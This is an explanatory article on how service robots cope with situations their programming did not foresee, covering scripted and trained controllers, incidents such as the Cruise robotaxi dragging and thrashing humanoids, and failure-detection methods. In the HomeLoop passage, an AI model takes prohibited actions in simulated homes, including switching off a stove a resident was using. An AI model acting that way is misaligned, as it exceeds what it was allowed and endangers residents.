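# How service robots can handle situations their programming did not anticipate

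## Service robots and the situations their scripts leave out

A service robot does useful work for people outside factory production, such as vacuuming floors, carrying supplies through hospitals, delivering meals, inspecting pipes or helping with care. Sales of professional service robots reached nearly 200,000 in 2024, 9% more than the year before, according to International Federation of Robotics figures in WFTV's *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks*.

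Engineers arrange a factory around its robots, but a service robot works in places that other people arrange for their own purposes and keep rearranging. Its makers build and check each behaviour for certain conditions, objects and events, which together form the robot's designed range. Sooner or later the robot meets an unforeseen situation, meaning one outside that range. Coping with it takes separate abilities: noticing that something is wrong, finding the cause, trying another action, and stopping safely if nothing works.

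### Robots in drains and sewers

The UK has 40,000 incidents of sewer flooding a year, and blockages cause a high proportion of them, according to Northumbrian Water's *Blockage detecting robot ready to patrol sewers*. Water companies have mostly relied on alerts that the level in the network is rising, which often come too late to get a crew there. Northumbrian Water is now leading trials of a robot called Pipebot Patrol in a live sewer at Seaham, County Durham. The robot works underground for hours at a time. It can detect debris while it is still building up and pinpoint its location, according to Northumbrian Water's *Roaming robot helps to detect pipework problems early*. People then clear the debris, though later versions of the robot might carry tools to do this.

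People also drive the robot that inspects the Thames Tideway Tunnel, London's 25-kilometre "super sewer". The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Keeping London's super sewer healthy with embodied AI* describes how a lifting cage lowers the robot down a shaft and operators at the surface steer it by radio while it records images and laser scans. Software searches the images afterwards. The engineers had no earlier pictures of the tunnel to train on, so they wrote a simple rule for blockages, which flags any object that is large, static and touching the ground. A first attempt at robotic inspection, with real-time autonomous navigation, ended in 2017–18 after it was found to cost two to three times as much as a conventional manual survey.

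A robot that clears sewers by itself is still a goal. The partners in PIPEON, a research project listed in the European Union's CORDIS database, want to build autonomous robots with manipulators that remove blockages of textiles and grease.

### How a script works

A script is behaviour that programmers write in advance as fixed steps and if-then rules, commonly using states, triggers and retries. A state is a stage of the job, such as driving to the drain or washing it. A trigger is a condition, such as a sensor reading or a timer running out, that moves the robot from one state to another. A retry repeats a failed step, often with a stronger setting, up to some limit. The script generally runs in a middle layer of the robot's software, above the fast loops that control single movements and below a planner that sets the goals.

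Take an invented robot that washes out floor drains. Its script runs like this:

1. The robot aims its water jet at the grate and starts at a pressure of 40 bar (one bar is roughly the pressure of the atmosphere).
2. A timer runs for 60 seconds. If the water has drained, the job is finished.
3. If water is still standing, the script raises the pressure by 20 bar and restarts the timer, up to a maximum of 100 bar.

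The jet runs at 40, 60, 80 and then 100 bar, reaching the top setting after three minutes. This rule is sensible for the deposits the programmer had in mind, such as grease or soap.

This time a cloth is stuck under the grate. Each increase in pressure packs it tighter, so the water can't drain and the floor floods. The robot should stop the jet, lift the grate and pull the cloth out.

Every part of the robot is working. The pump delivers the pressure, the sensor correctly registers standing water, and every rule fires as written. The problem is that both a stubborn deposit and a cloth can meet the trigger "water still standing after 60 seconds", and the script has only one response.

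### How a trained controller differs

A controller is the program or trained network that turns sensor readings into movements. Research papers call a trained controller a policy. To train one, engineers collect recorded examples of the task instead of writing out rules, and a training procedure adjusts a neural network until its outputs resemble the examples. The examples usually come from people steering the robot through the task. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a robotics specialist describes people doing this hundreds of times for a single skill.

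The newsletter Understanding AI describes one example, RT-2, a model that Google announced in 2023. The network receives a camera image and an instruction, such as to move a drinks can to a particular photograph. It outputs a short row of numbers that specify the gripper's target position, its three angles of rotation, and how far to open or close it. The arm moves a few inches, then the network receives a new image with the same instruction and outputs new numbers. Moving the can may take dozens of these rounds. Google called RT-2 a vision-language-action model, a name now used for networks of this kind.

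A network like that has no line such as "if the water stands, raise the pressure" for a programmer to correct. If it was trained on enough varied examples, it might lift the grate for a kind of cloth that appeared in none of them, which the script could never do. This is generalisation, or performing correctly in places, with objects or on tasks that were absent from programming and training. But a trained controller has a designed range too, and its limits are harder to find because they depend on the training examples and tests rather than on readable rules. It also outputs a movement for any image, however unfamiliar, whereas a script that runs out of rules can halt with an error.

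### Why no list of exceptions is complete

A programmer could repair the drain script by adding the obvious rule about cloths, but it would then need rules for bottle caps, a screwed-down grate, and a main sewer that is already full.

Fully stating the conditions for an action to succeed would take an impractical number of qualifications. The Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy called this the qualification problem in *Circumscription* (1980). Crossing a river by rowboat, for example, requires unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other, and anyone can still think of another requirement. McCarthy imagined giving a river-crossing puzzle to an inventive dunce, who first proposes using a bridge or a helicopter, since the puzzle never ruled them out. When he is told the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

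McCarthy's remedy was a formal rule for jumping to conclusions. A boat can cross the river unless something prevents it, and the reasoner conjectures that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the known facts. If the facts imply no obstacle, it plans to row across. If it then learns of a leak, it withdraws that conclusion, which ordinary logic does not allow because new facts never remove a result. McCarthy held that such conclusions may be taken for granted in a puzzle but are only hypotheses on a real river bank.

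The drain script relies on a hypothesis of this sort, that only a deposit is stopping the water, and it cannot withdraw it. McCarthy admitted that his approach had a drawback, since the reasoner's vocabulary must include vague entities such as "something wrong with the boat". For a robot, that drawback seems worth accepting, because a program that can represent "something is wrong with this drain" can shut off the jet before anyone knows what is wrong.

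McCarthy doubted that probabilities could handle the situations a script leaves out, because people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they consider unusual possibilities or estimate how likely they are. An engineer has much the same trouble assigning a probability to a robot encountering a cloth if nobody thought of the cloth during design.

People who ran robots in furnished rooms met the problem in practice. In 2013 Küstenmacher, Akhtar and colleagues, in *Unexpected Situations in Service Robot Environment*, sorted the most frequent failures they had seen while their Care-O-bot 3, a household research robot, performed in demonstrations and competitions. They were interested in failures that occur although all the robot's internal components work. They proposed four classes, which the drain robot can illustrate:

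- **Disturbances.** Somebody kicks the hose while the jet is running.
- **Imperfect perception.** The sensor registers foam as standing water.
- **Inadequate planning.** The rule for an action omits a condition that matters.
- **Chaining of action sequences.** Washing leaves the grate slippery, and the gripper, which normally copes, cannot hold it in the next step.

*Towards Robust Task Execution for Domestic Service Robots* (Kuestenmacher, Akhtar and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of inadequate planning. A robot has to put a die on a table. When the robot releases it, the die lands on an edge, rolls, and falls to the floor. The robot's conditions for letting go were all satisfied, but they did not include the angle at which the gripper held the die.

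The cloth probably belongs in the same class, since the rule for raising the pressure omits the condition that water can shift the blockage. It would also fit under imperfect perception, because no sensor covers the space beneath the grate, or under disturbances, because somebody dropped the cloth there. The researchers themselves called their classes ad hoc, and a second abstract of the work, in the bibliography of their university, H-BRS, lists among its open questions how to find new categories and how to keep them from overlapping. A designer can use the four classes as a checklist, but they don't ensure that the list of situations inside each one is complete. Küstenmacher (2019), in *Improving the Reliability of Service Robots in the Presence of External Faults*, attributed such failures to an infinite number of unforeseeable situations.

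How much this matters depends on how often it happens. Suppose the drain robot does ten jobs a day, every day of the year, and one job in 200 brings a situation that is not on the list. The robot would face about 18 unlisted situations a year, and an operator with 100 such robots would face about five a day.

Adding a rule after each incident helps, but perhaps less than expected. If 100 equally rare situations make up the one-in-200 rate, a rule for cloths cuts the yearly figure from 18.25 to 18.07, and ten new rules cut it to about 16.4. In practice, some situations are probably more common than others, so the first few rules should help more than this and later ones less. Snijders (2016), in *Symbolic and Non-Symbolic Failure Interpretation and Recovery Using a Domestic Service Robot*, concluded that dealing with new failures is in many cases a household robot's default state, although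 the research literature often treats it as the exception.

### Completing, recovering and doing no harm

Saying that a robot "handles the unexpected" can mean that it completes the task anyway, recovers after a failure, or does no harm while failing. A robot can do one of these without doing the others.

A drain robot that spots the cloth before it starts, lifts the grate to remove it and then washes the drain has completed the task without anything going wrong. If it runs the jet for a minute, detects the rising water, stops, pulls out the cloth and resumes, it has recovered, meaning that it restored a workable situation so that the task could go on. A robot that cannot lift the grate can do neither, but it can still shut off the jet at 40 bar and call a cleaner. This is a fallback, which is what a robot does when it gives up the task. Here it prevents a flood but leaves the drain dirty.

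A robot can even complete its script while causing harm that the script doesn't detect. Suppose that at 100 bar the jet forces the cloth through the grate and down the pipe. The water drains, the timer condition is met and the script records a success, but the blockage is now where nobody can reach it.

Benchmarks have begun to test these abilities separately. *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a suite built on 90 basic household tasks, has dedicated tests for manipulation, failure recovery, robustness, working out what needs doing, and reasoning about context. None of these five categories is avoiding harm, so a good score would not show that a robot can do that.

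### Where autonomy stands

In February 2026 Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed the evidence for the research institute Epoch AI. They considered only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control, which excludes the scripted and remotely steered machines that make up most of the industrial robots in use. They placed 14 tasks in five grades of readiness:

| Grade | Tasks |
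|---|---|
| Early research stage | Assembling flat-pack furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Transporting a person through a building; delivering food |
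| Production deployment | Picking varied items in a warehouse; underwater inspection |

Robots that mainly move about are in commercial use, but most robots that handle objects are not. The reviewers attribute this difference to navigation's tolerance for small errors. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course, but one reaching for a glass must be more accurate and also manage contact forces. Warehouse picking is an exception because the operator can design the building around the robot. To pull a wet cloth from under a grate, a robot has to handle an object in a place that nobody designed for robots.

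Rivière and Denain also found that developers rarely demonstrate transfer (generalisation), and they advised readers not to assume it unless a test shows it. The main exceptions were laundry and tidying, which robots had done with some success in homes new to them. Another company, Loki Robotics, had run cleaning robots on campuses and in offices for over six months, but a person still had to take over by remote control in many unusual cases.

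Evidence on transfer has improved since then. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites a result from Figure AI, whose robots completed 56% of whole tasks in 30 homes that were absent from training. The company counted every run that needed a safety intervention as a failure, a stricter measure than most.

A robot that moves to a new home can also cause new kinds of harm. *HomeLoop* (2026) tested AI models in simulated households where a robot works alongside connected devices. One model, Gemma, passed 60% of a selection of tasks in the original house but only 42% of the same selection in ten other homes. It also took prohibited actions in 15 runs in the new homes, after none in the original house. In seven of the eight homes where the researchers ran a cooking task, Gemma switched off the stove while a resident was using it.

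Liu Shaoshan, who directs a robotics research centre in Shenzhen, said that the greatest difficulty for home robots is working safely and reliably over long periods in changing surroundings, more than making any single movement (Gong, 2026, *居家机器人，何时进家门？*). Gong was reporting from a technology fair in Wuzhen, where the crowd had prevented a robot dog from demonstrating how it finds lost objects.

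Companies that already sell household robot services use people to handle situations the robots can't. Tau Robotics began offering humanoid cleaners in San Francisco in mid-2026 at $30 an hour. Technicians in headsets watch through the robots' cameras and step in when one gets stuck. The company's chief executive told CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that humans mostly direct where the robot vacuums. He expects to phase the technicians out in 2028 or 2029.

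## What goes wrong when a script runs outside its designed range

A robot that gets stuck usually stands still until somebody frees it, but a robot can do more damage when its sensor readings trigger a rule whose action is harmful in that situation. The best-documented accident of this kind happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged an injured pedestrian along the road while trying to pull over.

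### Why the best record comes from a road vehicle

Much like a service robot's script, the taxi's software sorted an event into a category and ran the response that engineers had chosen for that category in advance. Road vehicles differ in their reporting requirements. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes, and a company that recalls its software has to describe the defect.

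Cruise also commissioned two investigations. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical cause. Cruise filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). Exponent's timeline times events around the impact to the nearest hundredth of a second.

Both reports have limits. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and GM. The public version of Exponent's report blacks out much of the passage on how the software chose its response to a collision. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who pieced the events together from the two reports, advised readers in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

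### The taxi that pulled over

A woman was crossing the street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan in the lane to the taxi's left hit her at about 35 km/h and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her at about 30 km/h and ran over her with a front wheel. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, then set off again at 1.83 seconds and dragged her about six metres at up to 12 km/h.

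The software had first detected her 38 seconds before the impact and correctly classified her as a pedestrian. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. Just before the impact, it registered an unidentified object in the road ahead, which triggered the brakes only a quarter of a second before contact.

A separate collision detector then used the most recent tracking data to work out which part of the car had been hit. The woman was so close to the car that its lidars (laser range sensors) could pick up only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The detector placed her beside the car and classified the crash as a side impact.

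The taxi was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but the response to this supposed side impact was milder, which was to pull over in the outermost lane. Although the taxi was already in that lane, its map had the edge of the lane labelled wrongly, so the software searched for another stopping place. With a correct map, the car would apparently have stayed where it was.

At this stage it made no difference that the car had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, because Cruise's engineers had made the collision detector treat anything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable person. This precaution allowed for uncertainty about what the car had hit, but not about where that person was afterwards.

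Pulling over after a collision is often right. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the response is meant to minimise safety risks and disruption, which often means leaving the traffic lane. If a cyclist's handlebar scrapes the door, for example, a car that stays in the lane could cause a second crash. Koopman suggested that Cruise may also have been reacting to the criticism it received when its stranded cars blocked streets.

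The taxi was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objected that the term is too strong, since it only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Moving the car to reach that state can itself be dangerous, as it was here with a person underneath the taxi.

The car's sensors kept picking up signs that something was wrong while it moved. One camera had the woman's lower legs in view the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. At 3.8 seconds a wheel began to spin because her body was resisting the car's motion. At 5.8 seconds the mismatch between the wheels' rotations triggered a monitor for vehicle malfunctions, which stopped the car three seconds later. Otherwise the program allowed the car to travel up to 30 metres while looking for a place to stop.

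Remote assistance staff in Arizona were connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. In a shorter paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman argued that the car would have avoided the dragging if it had waited for their confirmation before moving.

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Like the drain robot, the car followed its rules as written. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on.

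### Was it foreseeable?

Cruise's chief executive reportedly called the accident an "edge case", and Koopman quotes staff who called tracking the pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical". It is hard to blame the developers for not writing a rule about a pedestrian thrown over the roof of the car in the next lane.

But the software could have responded safely without anyone foreseeing the Nissan. Koopman proposes that it should have to know the position of every vulnerable person, including anyone who might be under the car, before it attempts any movement. This rule would also cover a cyclist who slides under the bumper. But it would leave some cars standing in traffic unnecessarily while they waited for clearance.

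Exponent and Koopman also differ over the first impact. Exponent calculated that the taxi would have missed the woman if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in its lane. Exponent still concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman concludes from the same figures that the taxi could have stopped. He adds that it had more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because its model predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived.

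### What Cruise changed

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Senior managers decided the data did not justify it. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused all its driverless cars two days later. On 2 November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles to update the collision detector. According to the recall report, a car with the new version would have remained stationary.

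Cruise estimated that, without the update, a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles when this one happened, so the expected number of such collisions by then was between about 0.05 and 0.5. Years of driving without an incident would therefore have been very weak evidence that the pull-over rule was safe, and a maker of cleaning robots with a small fleet would learn even less from an accident-free record.

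### A dance routine next to a table

The service robot incidents of 2026 were documented in much less detail. In one of the better-documented cases, early in the year, a humanoid robot that danced for guests at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, knocked plates and chopsticks off a table, and staff had to restrain it.

There are two explanations for why the dancing robot at Haidilao knocked over tableware. Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying* quotes the company as saying that staff had brought the robot closer to a table than usual at a guest's request and that the limited space affected its movement. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* (Ngo, 2026) cites an employee who said that someone had accidentally started a more vigorous dance. Both could be true, and either one takes the robot outside its designed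 range.

The American Bazaar reported that the movements were preprogrammed. Swinging the arms through a fixed sequence is harmless in an open space, and staff know what to expect. But the sequence depends on nothing being within reach. None of these accounts mentions a sensor that checked this, so the error was probably an assumption in the routine rather than a wrong measurement.

Nobody was hurt, but the robot was difficult to stop, and three servers ended up pulling it away by a strap on its neck. *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance* (Jacobs) describes an employee holding the robot with one hand while apparently searching a phone app for the controls. The robot may have had an emergency switch that the staff didn't know how to use.

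The only reported change is to the robot's position. Particle.news' *Haidilao Reinstates Dancing Robot After Viral Cupertino Incident* reports third-hand that an employee said the robot was back at work near the entrance. If so, the restaurant moved the robot back inside its designed range, but another guest's request could take it outside that range again.

Haidilao insisted that the robot had not malfunctioned. After a humanoid kicked a small child in the stomach at a public demonstration, engineers similarly told reporters that it was functioning "as intended" (Prada, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*). These answers may well be accurate, but they only establish that the robot did what its makers had programmed or trained it to do, which was also true of the taxi.

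### A balance controller without a floor

In July 2025 a Unitree H1, a 180-centimetre humanoid robot, began to thrash while hanging from a crane at REK, a robot combat company. The crane came down and narrowly missed the technicians. REK's Cix Liv explained that the team had run a full-body policy (a trained controller) while the robot's feet were off the ground. Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, cautions that nobody has independently verified the video and that some viewers suspected a publicity stunt.

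The explanation is plausible even if the video isn't. A balance controller measures how far the body is tilting and moves the legs to correct it, which works because the feet push against the floor. Without a floor, the same leg movements fail to right the body and may set it swinging. The sensors then measure more tilt, and the controller responds with larger movements. Dynamic Business describes this as a feedback loop.

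A toy calculation shows how small a change can make a robot's corrections increase its tilt. Suppose the robot tilts by 10 degrees and each correction removes a share *g* of the remaining tilt. After *n* corrections, the tilt is 10 × (1 − *g*)ⁿ degrees. On the floor, with *g* = 0.5, it falls to 5 degrees and then 2.5. Now suppose that in the air each correction increases the tilt by half, so *g* = −0.5. The tilt grows to 15 degrees, then 22.5, then about 34. The controller is the same in both cases, and only the sign of its effect on the body has changed. The numbers are only an illustration, because a real humanoid has many joints and limits on how hard they can push.

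Another H1 had thrashed while tethered to a stand in a video from May 2025, and engineers switched it off before it hurt anyone. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* similarly suggests that the tether made the robot's software register a fall, but presents this as conjecture that Unitree had not confirmed. Heise's *Malfunction* notes that hanging a humanoid from a frame is a common way to test its movements without letting it fall over. Liv's published remedy was to tell people "Don't do that", but a check for contact under the feet before the controller starts seems an obvious addition.

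In a third Unitree case, shown in a video from China, a smaller model called the G1 lost its balance in front of a crowd, thrashed on the ground and hit a man in the nose. He was apparently its operator and had tried to catch it. Futurism's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* quotes an explanation from Eren Chen, who claims to work for another robot company, Booster Robotics. Chen says Unitree's training produces a controller that does whatever it takes to stand up after a fall. That would be dangerous to a person leaning over the robot, though useful in an empty hall. Chen may work for a competitor, and the article mentions no inside knowledge, but fallen G1s often thrash in other videos too.

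Pulling over, keeping balance and getting up are meant to make things safer or restore normal operation. Robots tend to start these actions after something has already gone wrong, when their information about their surroundings is least reliable. Designers should probably check the assumptions behind these actions more strictly than those behind ordinary work.

Even standing still can go wrong outside the situations it was designed for. In Macau in March 2026, a woman stopped on a narrow pavement to look at her phone, and a humanoid robot stopped behind her. When she turned round, it startled her so badly that she went to hospital as a precaution, though she had no physical injury. According to The Indian Express' *‘Tech needs manners’* (2026), the head of the education centre that owned the robot said that it had simply been waiting and that its lights may have frightened her. Waiting was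 much better than pushing past her, but it would have been better to wait a metre or two further back.

### The same pattern in the drain script

The taxi, the dancer and the hanging humanoid each misread their situation, and their programmed responses made things worse. Nothing checked whether those responses were having the intended effect, except for the taxi's malfunction monitor, which worked by luck. No person could step in soon enough to prevent the harm.

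The drain script has all of these weaknesses. It treats the cloth as a deposit and uses the jet on it, which packs the cloth tighter (a later section explains why). The water therefore stays, which triggers the next increase in pressure, so the robot keeps responding to a blockage that it is making worse.

Such a loop is worse than a response that merely continues to do harm, because each response triggers a stronger one, as with the drain robot and the hanging humanoid. By contrast, the taxi's movement did not make it pull harder, and the dancer would have swung its arms just as widely if it had missed the table. However, a loop can be detected. By the third minute, the drain script has raised the pressure twice without success, and a programmer could have made it stop when that happened.

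The script only checks whether the water has drained. A slowly shrinking puddle and a flood spreading across the room both count as "still standing", so the script raises the pressure in either case. It also has no step for calling anyone, even at 100 bar, although three minutes is plenty of time to alert a cleaner in the same building.

Cruise had people on call and a working connection to them, but the software started the taxi's second movement without waiting for them, and that movement lasted only seven seconds. People on call can help only if the robot holds still until they have had a chance to look. Waiting is easy for the drain robot, which can shut off the jet and leave the water where it is, but a car waiting in a traffic lane blocks the street. A company that has already annoyed a city this way will be tempted to automate the decision.

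The taxi stopped after six metres because a monitor detected that its wheels were not turning as they should. The software had not recognised that a person was under the car, and making it do so would have been hard. The drain robot could likewise stop when it detects that the water is rising. Checking the effect of an action looks like an easier place to start than recognising every situation in which the action is wrong.

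### What incident records leave out

Most of the robot incidents above became public because someone filmed them. Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (2026) lists several more, including a Unitree robot that hit a boy in the face at a show in March. People often film performances, but a robot that floods a plant room at night may leave no record except a repair bill, so the published cases probably overrepresent dancing humanoids relative to cleaning machines.

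Footage also tends to show what happened but not why. On 14 November 2026, a serving robot carrying hot soup collided with a young boy in a restaurant in Pocheon, South Korea, and he suffered second-degree burns on his arm. He had looked back for a moment while walking towards the robot. The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026) reports that his guardian, who took the story to a television programme, called for covers and for hot dishes to be carried lower down, but it gives no technical cause. It is unclear whether the robot was operating outside its designed range without knowing if it detected the boy or tried to brake.

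A list of incidents also can't give a rate without the number of hours or jobs in which nothing happened, which the restaurant and humanoid reports don't include. Cruise knew its mileage, searched its historical driving data and ran extensive simulations, but the high end of its estimate was still ten times the low end. The recall report also leaves out the occasions on which pulling over prevented a second crash, so readers can't tell from it whether the old rule did more harm than good overall.

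Compulsory reporting helps, but it doesn't catch every incident. When NHTSA investigated how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, it had two crash reports that the company was required to file. It learned from public reports of two more cases, in which cars had encroached on people in crosswalks.

Companies can leave a robot's crucial actions out of even compulsory reports. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA about the San Francisco crash left out the dragging, as Koopman notes, although the regulator received the full video within hours of a meeting on 3 October. The company also told journalists that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact, and kept saying this after senior staff knew otherwise. The dragging apparently first became public on 6 October, when Forbes quoted a local politician. Until then, anyone compiling accidents from press coverage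 would have recorded this one as a collision after which the robot correctly stopped.

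## Stating what the robot expects and noticing when it is wrong

The wheel monitor that stopped the Cruise taxi helped only by luck, but a designer can build checks like it on purpose. For each step of a task, the designer writes down what the step assumes, which reading would contradict that, and what the robot should then do. For the drain robot the list might look like this, with invented figures:

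| Reading | Assumption | Contradicted if | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water level | The level falls while the jet runs | It has risen after 10 seconds | Shut off the jet |
| Pressure | A higher setting drains the water faster | The water drains no faster after an increase | Shut off the jet and leave the setting alone |
| Time | Washing takes at most three minutes | Water is still standing after three minutes | Shut off the jet and call a cleaner |
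| Camera | Only water and loose dirt lie around the grate | Fabric or another solid object is visible | Keep the jet off and take a closer look |

The check in the first row would detect the cloth, a bottle cap or a full main sewer without naming any of them, because each keeps the water from draining. But this kind of alarm doesn't identify the cause, so the robot has to find it afterwards. The table also contains only the assumptions somebody noticed. If the jet forces the cloth down the pipe before the camera sees it, the water drains and the robot gets no alarm.

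A program can write part of such a list. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and outputs text. Before the robot's first attempt, the model turned the instruction and the initial camera images into an explicit condition for completing the task. It checked that condition periodically and, at shorter intervals, compared recent images with the initial ones to decide whether to intervene.

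The readings must also be recent. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that is interrupted while rinsing a dark cloth it used to wipe up paint. A task record that lists the cloth as cleaned is poor evidence that no paint remains. Similarly, a picture of the grate taken before the jet started is poor evidence of what lies under the foam a minute later. The table should therefore probably also state how old each reading may be.

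### Limits on force, time and progress

A failure detector is a program that watches a running robot and signals when the task is going wrong. The simplest kind compares one reading with a fixed limit. A force limit stops an arm that pushes harder than the task should require, and a time limit ends a step that takes too long. A progress limit requires some quantity to change by a minimum amount within a given time.

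A progress limit would let the drain script distinguish a shrinking puddle from a spreading one, which its timer can't do. Such limits need no training data, and an engineer can see at once why an alarm went off. But one number has to suit every normal job, so if the limit is loose enough for a slow but working drain, the alarm may come late at a drain that normally empties in seconds.

### Comparing predictions with measurements

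A detector can instead calculate what a sensor should read, given what the robot is doing, and raise an alarm when the measured value differs too much. Engineers call the difference a residual.

Suppose the jet adds 15 litres a minute to a puddle of half a square metre. A clear drain removes 25 litres a minute, so the level should fall by 20 millimetres a minute, or about 3 millimetres in 10 seconds. With the cloth in place, almost nothing drains and the level rises by 5 millimetres in 10 seconds, so the residual is about 8 millimetres. If the sensor is accurate to a millimetre or two, the robot can shut off the jet after 10 seconds, well before the script's first pressure increase. This calculation assumes that the puddle keeps its size. A real puddle spreads as it floods, so the level rises more slowly than predicted, and the direction of the change is more reliable evidence than the exact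 amount.

Nobody can write such a formula for folding a towel, but a network can learn to predict from recorded runs. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) trained one network on camera images from successful and failed runs to output a risk between 0 and 1. A second network takes a compressed version of the current image and the controller's next movements, and predicts the compressed image that will follow. The first network's final stage then rates the risk in the predicted image. An alarm goes off if the current or predicted risk is too high, so the robot could stop before making a bad movement.

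On a real robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes, the balanced accuracy averaged 0.80. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that raise an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't, so guessing gives 0.5. To check whether the predictions depend on the planned movements, the researchers replaced those movements in simulation with ones from another run of the same task, and the predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The real robot kept going after alarms, so the tests don't show how many failures an early stop would have prevented. *Foresight* (2026) describes a related detector for long tasks, which also uses a network that predicts the results of actions.

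### Inconsistent plans

Many trained controllers plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor called Sentinel that measures how much the overlapping parts differ and adds up the differences over the run. A robot that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right gets a high total.

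Sentinel, an early system for detecting robot failures, checked whether a robot's plans stayed consistent from one step to the next. This check can miss a robot that confidently puts an object in the wrong place, so Sentinel also used a vision-language model to judge whether the task was progressing. Together the two parts detected over 97% of failures, 18% more than either part alone. The consistency check was slow because it needed many sampled plans at every step. In later tests with 256 samples, one check took about 1.45 seconds.

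In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) found three recurring patterns in failed runs: repeating a useless action, nearly stopping, and making large movements that achieve nothing. The most common pattern depends on the controller. The researchers trained detectors using only the irregularity and size of the planned movements in place of failure labels. On a controller that tended to swing its arm about, these detectors distinguished failing moments from normal ones fairly well. On π0, which tends to repeat the same unsuccessful grasp, they did worse than chance, presumably because a repeated grasp looks steady and deliberate.

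The drain script would also look steady, because its plan would not change even as the floor flooded. Only a check on the water would reveal the problem.

### Reading a controller's internal features

When a trained controller processes an image, its network produces thousands of intermediate numbers called internal features. *SAFE* (2025) is based on the finding that these features differ between runs that are going well and runs that are failing, and that the difference is similar across tasks. In one example, when a robot dropped a pot halfway through a task, the features moved into a region typical of failures in other tasks.

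SAFE uses this in four steps:

1. Engineers run the controller on several tasks and label each whole run as a success or a failure.
2. At every time step, they record the features from the network's last layer.
3. They train a small second network to turn the features into a failure score.
4. During a new run, the robot raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

The scoring takes less than a millisecond per step. In simulation, SAFE reached an average ROC-AUC of 78 on tasks absent from the detector's training, compared with 74 for the best alternative. An ROC-AUC of 78 means that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. However, several of the controllers had already trained on the simulated tasks, so these were new only to the detector. The researchers also tested SAFE on a real arm,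 collecting 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks. In these tests, the alarm went off after events such as the controller freezing or an object slipping from the gripper.

SAFE's training labels are a weak point because each one covers a whole run. If a robot grasps a carrot perfectly and then drops it beside the bowl, the good grasp is labelled as part of a failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the whole-run labels but changes the training. The detector's highest score in a failed run has to exceed its highest score in a successful one, wherever in the run each occurs. Within a failed run, the average score after the sharpest jump also has to exceed the average before it. The detector learns roughly when things went wrong, even though nobody marked the moment.

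This approach gave some of the best results so far. On a real robot arm, with tasks new to the detector, balanced accuracy was 0.91 on a set of cube tasks and 0.97 on a set of kitchen tasks, compared with 0.80 and 0.88 for the better version of SAFE on the same runs. The detector reached only 0.71 on unseen tasks in a harder simulated benchmark, so the kitchen result may not carry over to other settings.

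### Learning only from successes

SAFE and its successor need recorded failures, which are scarce for situations that nobody foresaw. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a system that trains detectors on successful runs alone and treats anything unfamiliar as a possible failure. In its most reliable version, a network learns to convert observations from successful runs into random noise centred on zero. An unfamiliar observation tends to land far from zero, and the squared distance is the failure score.

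Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots when the best-performing score was used for each test. An engineer who has to choose one score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

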